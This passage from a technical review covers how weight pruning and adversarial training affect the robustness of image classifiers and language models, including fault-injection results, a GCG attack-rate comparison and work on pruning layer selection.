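| Weights pruned | PGD accuracy, no faults | Clean accuracy, 40% faults | PGD accuracy, 40% faults |
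|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Pruning had no consistent effect on sensitivity to faults. The moderately pruned networks did best at 40% faults, while the unpruned and the most heavily pruned ones did worst. At 80% faults, all of them performed close to chance.

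The variation between runs makes even this pattern uncertain. Four runs at 84% clean accuracy and one at 15% would produce roughly the average and spread in the first row, so a single collapsed network may be much of the reason the unpruned networks appear weaker. The 21-point difference in PGD accuracy between the unpruned and the 40%-pruned networks has a standard error of about 13 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial effect of pruning in either direction.

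Adversarial training had a clearer effect. Adversarially trained networks began losing clean accuracy at lower fault rates than naturally trained ones, and the difference became noticeable at fault rates above 20%. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to where faults easily disturb it, but they say their results don't prove this. They plan to test other datasets, other networks and real hardware.

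They cite an earlier finding by Cheney and colleagues that random weight changes do much more harm in the lower layers of convolutional networks than in the higher ones. MRS gave the opposite ranking for ResNet-18, but it measures the effect of the worst change to a layer rather than a random one. An engineer therefore can't rely on MRS to identify which layers need protection from random faults.

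### When the input is text

A language model processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel by 8/255, because a token can only be replaced with another token, which can change the meaning. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model fail, instead of robust accuracy within a numerical budget.

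Adversarial training also takes more computation on text because text is discrete. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to change those numbers, but the changed list usually matches no real token. Finding harmful text therefore takes a longer search, and full adversarial training has to repeat that search throughout training on a model with billions of weights.

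Training only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix saves computation. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses a low-rank defence on Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights. On a spam-detection task, the defence cut the success rate of GCG, a common automated attack, from 96% to 8%. On a password-matching task, it cut the rate only from 92% to 52%, while R2D2, an earlier defence, cut it to 4%. These results are about reducing the computation needed for the defence and do not show how robust a pruned language model is.

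The closest evidence on pruned models comes from *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), which used GSM-Plus, a collection of altered school mathematics problems. Pruned models did poorly on these problems, while quantization made little difference. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 13 points for two large unpruned models and by about 16 points for two small unpruned models.

GSM-Plus is a weaker test of robustness than an attack, because its alterations are fixed in advance rather than chosen to fool a particular model. The pruned models also failed to reason coherently, and their scores on a related reasoning test fell to zero. Their poor results on GSM-Plus may therefore reflect a general loss of mathematical ability rather than a specific loss of robustness.

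Other researchers have varied the pruning ratio between the layers of language models, but to preserve ordinary performance rather than adversarial robustness. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) points out that SparseGPT and Wanda, two widely used pruning methods, set layer ratios uniformly or by hand-made rules. It instead uses another language model to choose the layers, and reports better factual knowledge and text prediction than structured pruning at about 45% sparsity. *Adapt-Pruner* (2025) scores the layers of Llama-3.1-8B by importance and tests common-sense reasoning. It cites evidence that the lower layers matter more.

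*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) chooses layers based on robustness in Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. It removes parts of the image representation as they pass through the model, but leaves all the weights in place. The model kept more robustness when the removal took place around layers 13 to 17. Moving an existing removal method from its original layer to these layers raised the paper's robustness score from 0% to 29.5%.

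No study seems to have used a robustness-based layer score such as MRS to prune the weights of a large language model. Bai and colleagues name vision transformers and language models as future work. The score should be fairly easy to adapt, because computing it involves changing weights, which are continuous even when the input is text. A researcher could collect harmful prompts once and measure how much changing each layer's weights raises the loss on them.

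The adversarial fine-tuning that gives MRPF most of its robustness would be harder to apply to language models. SparseGPT and Wanda prune trained models without compute-intensive retraining, so a poor choice of layers is less likely to be corrected later. The finding that the pruning criterion hardly matters after 90 epochs of TRADES may therefore not hold for language models.
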